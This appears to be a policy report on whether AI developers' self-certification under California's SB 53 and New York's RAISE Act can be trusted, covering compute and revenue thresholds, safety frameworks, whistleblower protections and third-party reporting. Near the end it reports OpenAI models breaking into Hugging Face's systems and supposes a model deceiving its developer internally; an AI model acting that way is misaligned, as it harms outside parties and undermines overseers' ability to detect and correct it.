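Companies can also escape review without manipulating their figures if the law measures the wrong thing. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) studied a reporting test based on the book value of the assets a buyer acquires. Accounting rules exclude most intangible assets, such as software a company developed for itself, from book value. The paper found that thousands of acquisitions went unreported as a result, and that the buyers in those deals gained share value and could charge prices further above their costs.

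Some disclosure and governance rules apply only to listed companies whose public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is above a threshold. A company can lower its float by issuing fewer shares or leaving more of them with insiders. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching of companies around three float thresholds that trigger costlier rules, and used the size of the bunching to work out what companies would pay to avoid them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021) explains that there would be no bunching if a rule cost nothing, because changing how a company raises money is costly and a company will do it to avoid a rule only if compliance would cost more.

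By this method, complying with each rule cost companies near the threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value, according to Columbia Business School. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how hard it is to change a float, which nobody observes directly. Bunching was also modest at the $75 million threshold associated with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It appeared after the act passed, mostly between 2003 and 2009, and had almost vanished by 2010 to 2015. So a costly rule doesn't always cause large or lasting bunching.

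Charities also manage their revenue to stay below regulatory thresholds. New York requires charities with revenue above certain amounts to have an accountant examine their financial statements, and St.Clair (2016), in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, found a clear cluster of charities just below those amounts. This rule closely parallels the AI laws' revenue test, although an audit takes up a far larger share of a small charity's budget than a safety report would of a large AI company's.

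Thresholds also distort the public record. Massachusetts asks factories why they stopped reporting a chemical, but they don't have to answer. From 1990 to 1999, factories stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times and gave a reason for 1,271 of them. In two thirds of those answers, the factory said it still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, calculated that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. This is a worst case, because it assumes that factories that dropped below the threshold kept releasing as much of the chemical as they last reported. Many of these factories had probably made real cuts, and the reasons they gave don't show whether they were aiming for the threshold. But treating the missing reports as zero pollution would still have overstated how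 fast pollution fell. Rankings that sorted factories into four groups by their releases could also be wrong up to 45% of the time.

### Is compute or revenue easier to manage?

A company can avoid the full set of duties in the AI laws by staying below either of two thresholds, 10^26 training operations or $500 million in revenue. Training compute is usually the easier one to control.

Developers choose the size of a training run in advance, so a company planning a run slightly above the threshold of 10^26 operations could plausibly shrink it to avoid the rule. Cutting a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations by 10% would bring it down to 9.9 × 10^25 and would probably make little difference to the model, because performance improves only gradually as compute grows. Deliberate avoidance is very unlikely for a company far above the threshold. A developer that wants to use 5 × 10^26 operations would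 have to cut more than 80% of them, which would defeat the purpose of the run.

The developer may also be able to move some computing outside the definition. Suppose it uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations in all, including 3 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model. The laws leave unclear whether the operations used to generate data count. If they don't, the total is 9 × 10^25. A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it, which the laws don't count because they cover only training. As with book value in merger review, companies could build more and more capable systems that fall outside the rule without doing anything to avoid it.

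However, later fine-tuning also counts toward the compute threshold, so a model that starts at 9.5 × 10^25 operations could cross it months after release, just as a contractor can outgrow its small-business status. A developer that doesn't keep a running total could become covered without noticing.

Revenue is harder to hide because customers, auditors, investors and the tax authorities also have records of it. A start-up raising money also wants to look as large as possible. But investors often hear about annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. A company that took in $60 million in December can advertise $720 million a year even if it took in only $400 million over the calendar year. The AI laws use calendar-year revenue, so an outsider who relied on the advertised figure to accuse the company of lying about its size would be wrong.

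A company with revenue close to $500 million has some control over whether the laws cover it. It could delay a large sale from December to January, or sell through a cloud provider and count only its own share of what customers pay. Suppose that customers spend $530 million on its models, $200 million of it through cloud providers that keep 20%. The company's revenue is $530 million if it counts everything customers paid and $490 million if it leaves out the providers' $40 million. Either treatment can be legitimate accounting, depending on the contract, but the laws refer to gross revenues and don't specify how to count such sales. It is also unsettled whether the company must count a large investor's revenue, which could matter even more.

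These methods would probably work for only a year or so. A successful AI company can double its revenue in a year, and turning away tens of millions of dollars in sales would cost far more than writing a safety framework. Federal contracting rules average receipts over five years, which makes revenue harder to time, but this would work poorly for the AI laws because it would keep a fast-growing developer below the threshold long after its yearly revenue had passed $500 million.

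### Why bunching tests fail for AI developers

A state that suspected threshold avoidance could not prove it with a bunching test, because there are too few AI developers. In the merger example, 46 deals were expected just below the line, so an excess of 18 stood out. If one AI developer would be expected just below 10^26 operations without any avoidance, chance alone would put two or more there about one time in four.

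The test also needs figures for companies on both sides of the threshold, but developers below it don't have to report their compute. Outsiders can estimate compute for some models, but often too roughly to distinguish 9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^26. Even a visible cluster would be hard to interpret, because 10^26 and $500 million are round numbers that a company might choose as targets for reasons unrelated to the law.

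With so few developers, though, a state doesn't need a statistical test. It could ask each company near the threshold why its training run stopped where it did. A written instruction to engineers to finish below 10^26 operations so that the law wouldn't apply would be far better evidence than a cluster of runs just under the threshold, but it might prove only that the company avoided the law legally.

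### Could an AI developer be unaware that the law covers it?

Unlike a small Minnesota factory, a company that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, employs lawyers and follows the debate over AI legislation can't believably claim that it didn't know about the law. If such a company fails to declare that it is covered, it has probably made a decision about its status, honestly or not.

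Companies are most likely to make an honest mistake about models they didn't train from scratch. A bank or software company with more than $500 million in revenue might fine-tune a model that another developer has released for anyone to download. Because the original training counts towards the computing total, on one reading the company now has a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning took very little computing. Like the factory whose supplier wouldn't reveal what was in a product, the company may have no way to find out how many operations the original developer used. A court might well decide that fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't make a company a frontier developer, but until a court rules, the company has to guess.

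Ruhl and colleagues argue that fines do little about violations by companies that are trying to comply but can't work out how. Clear official guidance would help those companies and make it harder for others to claim that they were confused. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California must make at the start.

A state could also ask companies directly. OSHA couldn't afford to mail a postcard to each of its 220,000 suspected non-filers, but California or New York could write to every company that might plausibly have trained a frontier model and ask for its compute, its revenue and why it thinks the law does or doesn't cover it. Neither state's law clearly obliges a company outside its scope to reply. If a company did reply, the state could compare its written reasoning with what its employees, investors and suppliers know.

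## Do companies keep to safety plans they write themselves?

Making companies write their own safety plans seems to reduce harm, but many of the plans are incomplete, and regulators have struggled to tell whether companies follow them. Reported pollution fell more in American states that made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals than in other states. Yet when the Department of Agriculture looked closely at 47 meat and poultry plants, which must write their own food-safety plans, it found significant violations at 44. SB 53 likewise requires large AI developers to write a frontier AI framework and follow it.

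### Rules that require a plan

Most safety rules either tell a company which equipment and methods to use or set a result it must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) described another approach, management-based regulation, in which the law makes a company study its own risks and plan how to control them but leaves the content of the plan to the company. Some versions also require the company to carry out its plan.

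Letting companies write their own safety plans makes sense when regulators can't easily measure the harm they want to prevent, and when companies are too varied, or change too quickly, for one set of rules. Chemical safety meets both conditions. No laboratory test shows that a plant is handling its chemicals safely, and a rule written for an oil refinery would be little use to a sewage works. The people who run each plant usually know best what could go wrong there.

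Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for regulating AI through safety plans that developers write themselves. They argue that fixed rules, or "guardrails", depend on the regulator knowing in advance how a technology will develop, and that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for that. A "leash" would require each developer to look for possible failures, test for them, keep records and revise its procedures as new problems appeared. Regulators could be stricter about a system with a bad record, for instance by requiring the developer to get its plan approved. They also warn that without continuing oversight, including some form of auditing, companies may just "go through the motions".

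Coglianese and Crum favor letting companies write their own rules largely because AI systems vary so much, from chatbots to self-driving cars. That reason is weaker for California's SB 53, which covers only a few developers with broadly similar technology and a short list of catastrophic risks. Better reasons are that the technology changes quickly and that the risk of a disaster that has never happened is hard to measure. But California requires safety plans without providing for inspections or audits, the arrangement Coglianese and Crum warn against.

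### Why a company might prefer not to look

Holding a company to its own plan can discourage it from planning well. Coglianese and Lazer show this with a simple calculation. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will turn up an improvement worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will turn up a hazard that the regulator would force the company to fix for $2 million:

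expected value = 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The company is now better off not looking, even if the study is free.

SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to have a framework, so they can't avoid the problem by having no plan. They can still do a shallow study or leave out hazards that officials are unlikely to spot. The law relies on developers because they know the most about their own systems, but they can also use that knowledge to judge which hazards they could hide without being caught.

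Massachusetts avoids the problem by not requiring companies to carry out their plans. Under its Toxics Use Reduction Act, factories have to trace the chemicals they use, plan how to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The Act goes back to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s campaigners looked likely to win a law banning or phasing out many chemicals, and industry negotiated a planning law to prevent that, according to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006).

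In one survey, about 80% of factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified in their plans. Using less of a chemical often saves money, so factories have their own reasons to follow through. An AI developer that finds a reason to delay a profitable release has no such financial incentive, and California would probably achieve little by requiring a plan and leaving the rest to the company.

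### Did the planning laws reduce pollution?

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country to test whether those in the planning states improved more than the rest. Her analysis accounted for other regulations, local attitudes to the environment, differences between plants, and changes over time unrelated to the laws.

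Plants subject to a planning law cut their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants did, according to Stavins and Miller's final project report, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*. They were also more likely to change their operations to create less pollution in the first place. The benefit seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because plants found the cheap improvements when writing their first plans and had little to add in later ones.

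The estimate relies on the factories' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, regulators' ability to monitor pollution could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well they can verify the reports. If a planning law pushed factories just under the inventory's reporting threshold, their remaining pollution would also drop out of the data and be wrongly counted as a reduction caused by the law. That could account for some of the 30%, though nobody has shown how much. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that these strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

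### Food-safety plans that inspectors couldn't judge

Food safety is a closer match for SB 53, because American food companies have to both write safety plans and follow them. Since the late 1990s, meat, poultry and fish processors have had to list what could contaminate their products, set limits at the critical steps (such as a minimum cooking temperature) and record whether they meet those limits.

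Three years after the Food and Drug Administration's rule on safety plans took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply with it. The agency could visit each processor only once a year, and inspectors looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

The Department of Agriculture had far more inspectors and kept a continuous presence in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw. Its inspectors could see whether staff followed the plan, but most lacked the training in microbiology to tell whether the plan was sound. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly under 1% of the total. Of the 44 with significant violations, 42 had failed to analyse their hazards completely. The sample is small, but so many failures despite the inspectors' constant presence suggest that expertise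 mattered more than access. An official posted to an AI developer would likewise need to know enough to spot dangers the framework had left out.

Food did get safer despite the bad plans. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from the seven main food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes. An incomplete plan may be better than none, since even for a careless hazard analysis somebody has to walk through the plant and ask what could go wrong.

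Regulators of catastrophic risk don't get figures like these. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, point out that it is hard to judge a rule meant to prevent disasters that are already rare. Five years without an AI catastrophe would be very weak evidence that the frameworks worked. The National Academies also note that governments usually combine planning rules with specific requirements aimed at known dangers. SB 53 has no such requirements, so a company with a poor framework has no minimum safety standard to meet under the law.

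### When a commitment is more than symbolic

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which companies follow through on commitments to police their own compliance. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had disclosed violations to the EPA and made such a commitment.

Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat from the regulator. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Self-regulation was therefore a poor substitute for inspections, because it worked better under close supervision and at facilities with better compliance records.

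These facilities volunteered, whereas SB 53 requires developers to write a framework, so the result about threats doesn't apply directly. The result about surveillance is more worrying for California, because the state has set up no routine way to monitor what developers do.

### Self-certified privacy promises

Europe and the United States have relied on a similar arrangement for personal data since 2000. European law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately, and America has no comparable general privacy law. Under a scheme called Safe Harbor, an American company could receive the data if it certified to the Commerce Department each year that it followed seven privacy principles. It also had to say so in a public privacy policy and offer people an independent way to complain. The department then added the company to a public list.

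Joining was voluntary, but a company that joined was legally bound to keep its promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claiming to follow privacy principles and not doing so. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it typically gets the company to accept an order, and can seek fines if the company violates the order.

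In 2008 Galexia, an Australian consultancy, compared the official list with companies' websites. The list had 1,597 entries, but 1,109 were left after Galexia removed duplicates, defunct organisations and lapsed memberships. It judged that only 348 of those, or 31%, met even the basic requirements. Common faults included privacy policies that left out required information and complaints procedures that ordinary people couldn't afford. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

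Galexia checked what companies had published and didn't test how they handled anyone's data, so its figures don't measure how many members broke the privacy principles in practice. The FTC's record is also skewed towards violations that outsiders could see. It brought about 40 Safe Harbor cases, the first in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. Nearly all of them concerned false claims of membership, which anyone could check against the list. Only three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, alleged that a company had broken the principles. The state could easily end up enforcing SB 53 in the same way, acting on missing frameworks and missing topics because those are visible from outside, and rarely on procedures that a developer ignored.

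The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The court was mainly concerned with American government surveillance and did not rule on how honestly companies certified themselves. The current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and still relies on annual self-certification and FTC enforcement. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed. At the start of 2026 the scheme was still in force and the appeal was pending.

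### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their safety promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. For example, one AI developer might say it will not release a model that scores above 50% on a particular test of biological-weapons knowledge until two outside teams have failed to get past its safeguards. Another might say it will consider all relevant evidence and apply the safeguards it judges appropriate. The Attorney General could check whether the first developer kept its promise, but the second could release almost anything and still claim to have kept its own.

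California's fines are probably too small on their own to make developers write vaguer safety policies. If a developer has a 20% chance of breaking a specific promise in a given year, and a 50% chance of being caught, it would pay an average of $100,000 a year at the maximum fine of $1 million. A company with more than $500 million in revenue wouldn't redraft its safety policy to avoid that. But a specific promise could also delay a release worth far more than the fine, and a lawsuit over a broken safety promise would embarrass the company even if the fine were small. Raising the fines without also requiring specific promises could make the policies vaguer.

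SB 53 requires a developer's safety plan to cover certain topics, and leaving one out is a violation. But the developer can describe how it "approaches" a danger threshold without giving a number, and it can rewrite an inconvenient promise as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

A developer can also keep its bolder promises in a document separate from its legal framework. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A company may have good reason to do this, such as wanting to experiment with safety practices it isn't ready to guarantee. However, breaking the voluntary policy does not in itself breach the legal framework, though a misleading statement about the policy could be unlawful if it concerned catastrophic risk.

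Regulators could demand more detail, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that very specific planning rules take away the flexibility that justified letting companies write the plans. The Food and Drug Administration compromised by pairing a general rule with detailed guidance. A fish processor could depart from the guidance if it could show scientifically that its own method was as safe. An AI regulator could similarly suggest thresholds and ask any developer that chose others to explain why.

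### Does publication push companies to be specific?

The usual reply to worries about vagueness is that the frameworks are public, so researchers, journalists, customers and employees can compare them. A company whose promises were emptier than its rivals' would then come under pressure to improve. There is some support for this from the pollution laws, where Stavins and Miller argue that annual progress reports helped by letting people compare factories in the same industry.

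Publicity has already led AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but it has done less to make those frameworks strong. Twelve companies released them after a summit in Seoul in 2024, before SB 53 required any. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally didn't quantify how much risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and few had a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

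SaferAI also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices in its competitors' frameworks. If comparison between companies worked as well as its supporters hope, the leading companies should have been much closer to that figure. But the scores reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management, and a company can lose marks for a practice that is weak but precisely described. The assessment came out just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it can't show whether legal liability has made frameworks vaguer.

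In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety plan by dropping a prominent commitment not to train more capable models if it couldn't be sure its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. Because the company blamed competition rather than the threat of penalties, this is weak evidence that the law encourages vagueness, but it does show that a developer can publicly abandon a specific, well-known promise. Publishing a plan also doesn't settle what an unclear promise means. OpenAI and its critics, for example, disagreed over the wording of its framework.

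## Who catches false self-certification?

People seldom misstate a figure that someone else also reports to the authorities. The IRS estimates that 1% of wage income is misreported, compared with 55% of income that only the taxpayer reports. Third-party reporting has the strongest evidence of any method for keeping self-certification honest, but it requires a third party who knows the facts. Employees come next, exposing more corporate fraud than any other group outside the company's leadership, especially where the law entitles them to a payment for doing so. Regulators sometimes catch a company by comparing its report with a second record, and they find least when they only read what companies send them.

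The AI laws set up no third-party reporting and pay no rewards. They rely mainly on employees, and protect only some of them.

### When someone else reports the same figure

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. An earlier version of the paper estimated that taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party also reported and 37% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so Danes evaded tax on about 2% of their income overall, and nearly nine-tenths of that evasion was in the 5% that only the taxpayer reported.

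NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, attributes the low overall evasion rate more to third-party reporting than to honesty. That is probably right, but the gap between 0.3% and 37% may exaggerate what new reporting rules would achieve. People who want to evade tax may choose work that pays in cash, and if new rules covered that work, some would look for another way to hide their income.

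American figures follow the same pattern. In the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), misreporting is 1% where a third party reports the income and withholds tax, as employers do with wages. It is 6% where a third party reports most of the income but withholds nothing, and 55% where there is little or no outside reporting, as with many one-person businesses. These percentages measure missing income, after subtracting overstatements, not the share of people who cheat. They come from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns, with an adjustment for income the auditors probably missed. The figures are old, but Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency delayed the update due in autumn 2025.

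An employer sends the same wage figure to the employee and the tax authority. A computer can compare that figure with the employee's tax return, so the authority doesn't need to suspect the employee before checking. The employee knows this, and would need the employer's help to get away with underreporting wages. But the employer normally deducts wages from its own taxable profit, so understating them would raise its tax bill.

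### Who exposes corporate fraud

A company's accounts have no complete second record of this kind. Before estimating how much corporate fraud stays hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied how the rest is discovered in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and read about 800 news articles on each to identify who first revealed it. In 64 cases, the company's own managers or board did. The table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

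| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
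| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The economists credited whoever started the exposure, even if someone else became famous for it. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. Only five of the 22 short-seller cases had a known short seller behind them, and the economists inferred the rest from unusual trading before the news broke. Employees may also have secretly tipped off journalists or regulators, which would make their true share higher. The table covers only frauds that came out, so we can't tell from it who would have found the others.

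The SEC's small share fits the fact that its reviewers mostly read filings. Industry regulators found twice as many frauds as the SEC, sometimes because they had demanded a company's records for an unrelated reason. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI developers' reports, the power to demand records.

Several of these groups would also be absent or less effective at catching false certification by an AI developer. Short sellers and analysts together exposed 28% of the frauds, but they mostly follow publicly traded companies. University engineers exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars, but outsiders can't access a model that a developer uses only internally. Detection would therefore depend more on employees and on journalists, who often rely on employees for information.

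### What rewards and protection do

Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of a fraud against the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds (41%) in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 19 of 135 (14%) in other industries. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, even with only 17 health care cases. The gap also remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had.

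Critics worry that rewards encourage false accusations. The economists found that weak lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere. This is only indirect evidence against that worry, because they counted shareholders' suits rather than employees' accusations.

Without a reward, employees who speak up usually lose more than they gain. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 10 of the 27 employee cases. Three settled whistleblower suits paid an average of $46.7 million, though the money took years to arrive.

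The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 relied on protecting whistleblowers instead. It required listed companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously, and strengthened the rules against firing them for it. The AI laws offer the same kind of protection. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed fell from 18% to 13%. Employees revealed only five frauds in the later period, so the fall could easily be chance, but nothing suggests that protection alone brought more people forward. The economists point out that a protected job is worth little if colleagues shun the whistleblower, promotions stop or the company goes bankrupt.

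### A security score that was off by 246 points

A recent case shows how a reward can expose a false technical self-assessment. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, had to apply a federal list of cybersecurity controls and report a score for its own compliance. A company with every control in place scores 110, and missing controls lower the score to a minimum of −203.

MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the Defense Department's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The company admitted these facts in a 2025 settlement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

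The consultant had found the error, but the company's head of security started the case by suing under the False Claims Act in January 2023, six months after the consultant's warning, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the $4.6 million settlement. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* calls it the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

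An AI developer's outside assessor would be in much the same position as the consultant. It could tell the developer that the developer wasn't following its framework and see nothing happen, because SB 53 doesn't require assessors to tell the state. The developer's head of security could still go to the Attorney General, but would get no share of any fine. The False Claims Act would help only if the false claim had brought in federal money, for instance under a contract requiring the developer to follow its framework.

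### Incident reports from Honda and Cruise

Since 2003, large carmakers have had to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a quarterly list of claims blaming a death or injury on a possible defect. Honda left out 1,729 of these claims between 2003 and 2014, according to the US Department of Transportation.

In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees noticed that Honda's quarterly reports omitted about half a dozen deaths and injuries. The incidents appeared in a spreadsheet Honda had given the agency for a recall of Takata airbags. When the employees called Honda, a manager explained that two of the omissions involved cars too old for the rule to cover and promised to look into the others. Honda never got back to them, and *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014) could not establish why. Honda changed how its staff entered new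 claims but did not commission a full audit until September 2014.

Klein, a lawyer Honda hired to do that audit, traced the omissions to its claims database. Staff didn't know that if they left one date field blank, the software treated the claim as a phone call, which Honda didn't have to list, and never passed it to the people who wrote the reports. The software also dropped claims in some general categories, such as "brakes", that matched no code in the government's system.

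The rule's scope was also in dispute. Under Honda's reading, only 431 of the missing claims were reportable. The other 1,298, or three quarters, were reportable only under a broader reading that included documents Honda had obtained for itself, such as police reports. In NHTSA's December 2014 *Consent Order*, Honda conceded that its reading had been wrong and agreed to pay $70 million, half of it for leaving out other kinds of information, such as some warranty claims.

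Klein found no sign of deliberate concealment, and his evidence is fairly good even though Honda was paying him. The same blank field also caused claims about pressure washers and outboard motors to be left out, though the rule didn't cover those products, and the missing car claims were spread across models roughly in proportion to sales. But some of Honda's legal staff knew after early 2012 that the reporting still needed fixing, and a software fault doesn't explain why they left it uncorrected.

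An AI developer that reads the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly could likewise leave most of its incidents out of its reports without fabricating anything. California could do as the NHTSA employees did and compare a developer's incident reports with its quarterly risk summaries, though prose documents are harder to match than lists of crashes.

When Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported a crash, it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car did not detect her underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

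Cruise employees did not mention the dragging when they briefed NHTSA the next morning. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct its account in a follow-up report ten days after the crash. The company accepted a criminal charge and a $500,000 fine under an agreement that suspended prosecution (US Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*).

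NHTSA could check Cruise's account because it had the video. An AI developer's nearest equivalent is its log of what a model did, but neither state's law requires a developer to attach logs to an incident report. Some AI incidents will have outside witnesses, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. But if a model deceives its developer inside the developer's own network, only employees are likely to know.

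### Which employees can speak up

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection for those employees. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, because SB 53 leaves the general whistleblower statute intact (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). Only "covered employees", who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore have less protection for reporting that a legal release might kill people.

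A covered employee may take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with power to investigate, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The list omits journalists, who exposed as many of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied as industry regulators did. The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects that the burden of reporting concrete dangers from released models falls on a vaguely defined group of employees, because developers need not report the specifics until harm has occurred.

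Early drafts also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers. The final amendment limited protection to employees, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The article adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Many of those contractors do work such as labelling data and would never see a safety decision. Losing protection matters more for outside testers and security consultants, who can know exactly which of a developer's claims are false and who depend on that developer for their next contract.

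Commentators disagree about what an employee punished for whistleblowing could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists damages, court orders and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. Employees can also use remedies under other laws, so the gap may matter less than it seems, but someone deciding whether to risk a career would want a clearer answer. SB 53 also gives staff at large developers an internal reporting channel, and Greenberg Traurig notes that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries of the reports, unless a report accuses them.

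Neither state pays whistleblowers a reward, and a share of the current fines would be a weak incentive. At the False Claims Act's rates, California's maximum fine of $1 million would yield $150,000 to $300,000. A senior researcher who reports their employer could easily lose more than that in one year's pay and shares.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. This general statute protects current employees, former employees and individual independent contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An outside tester may therefore be safer reporting a developer in New York than in California, even though California has whistleblower rules specific to AI. Employees whose contracts fall under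 another state's or country's law may not be protected by either state's rules.

### Could cloud and chip suppliers report training compute?

A third party often has a record related to a developer's training compute. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many it supplied and for how long. A state could require providers to report every customer that rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, then compare the names with New York's public list of filers.

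The provider's record would give a ceiling and not the true total. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second:

30,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations

Chips run well below their top speed in training. At 40% of top speed, the customer would have performed about 1.04 × 10^26 operations and crossed the threshold, but at 30% it would have performed 7.8 × 10^25 and stayed below it. The record would therefore justify asking the customer whether it crossed the threshold, but couldn't settle the matter. The record is more informative when the maximum is low, because a customer whose rented chips could have performed at most 5 × 10^25 operations can't have trained a frontier model on those chips alone.

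Chips that train models can also run them for users. A company with a popular product might rent far more than the threshold amount without training anything large, and the provider couldn't always tell the difference without looking closely at what its customer was doing. Developers would resist that, because some providers build competing models and even a bill can reveal when a developer's next model is due. A developer could also split a project between providers so that each saw only part of it. The state would then have to add the parts together, and it might have no power over a provider abroad.

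Suppliers are also less independent than employers are in the tax system. Google rents out computing, trains frontier models and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft also have large stakes in developers that use their clouds. Cloud providers lack the incentive that employers have to report wages in full, because they gain nothing by reporting a valued customer to a regulator.

Developers with their own data centres would have no cloud bills to send. Chip makers could report their sales, but buyers can resell or lease out the chips, and sales records don't show how the chips were used. Google also designs its own chips. This is a limited problem because companies with that many chips are few and well known, and nobody seriously doubts that they are above the compute threshold. The doubtful cases are newer companies near 10^26 operations, which are more likely to rent their computing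 power.

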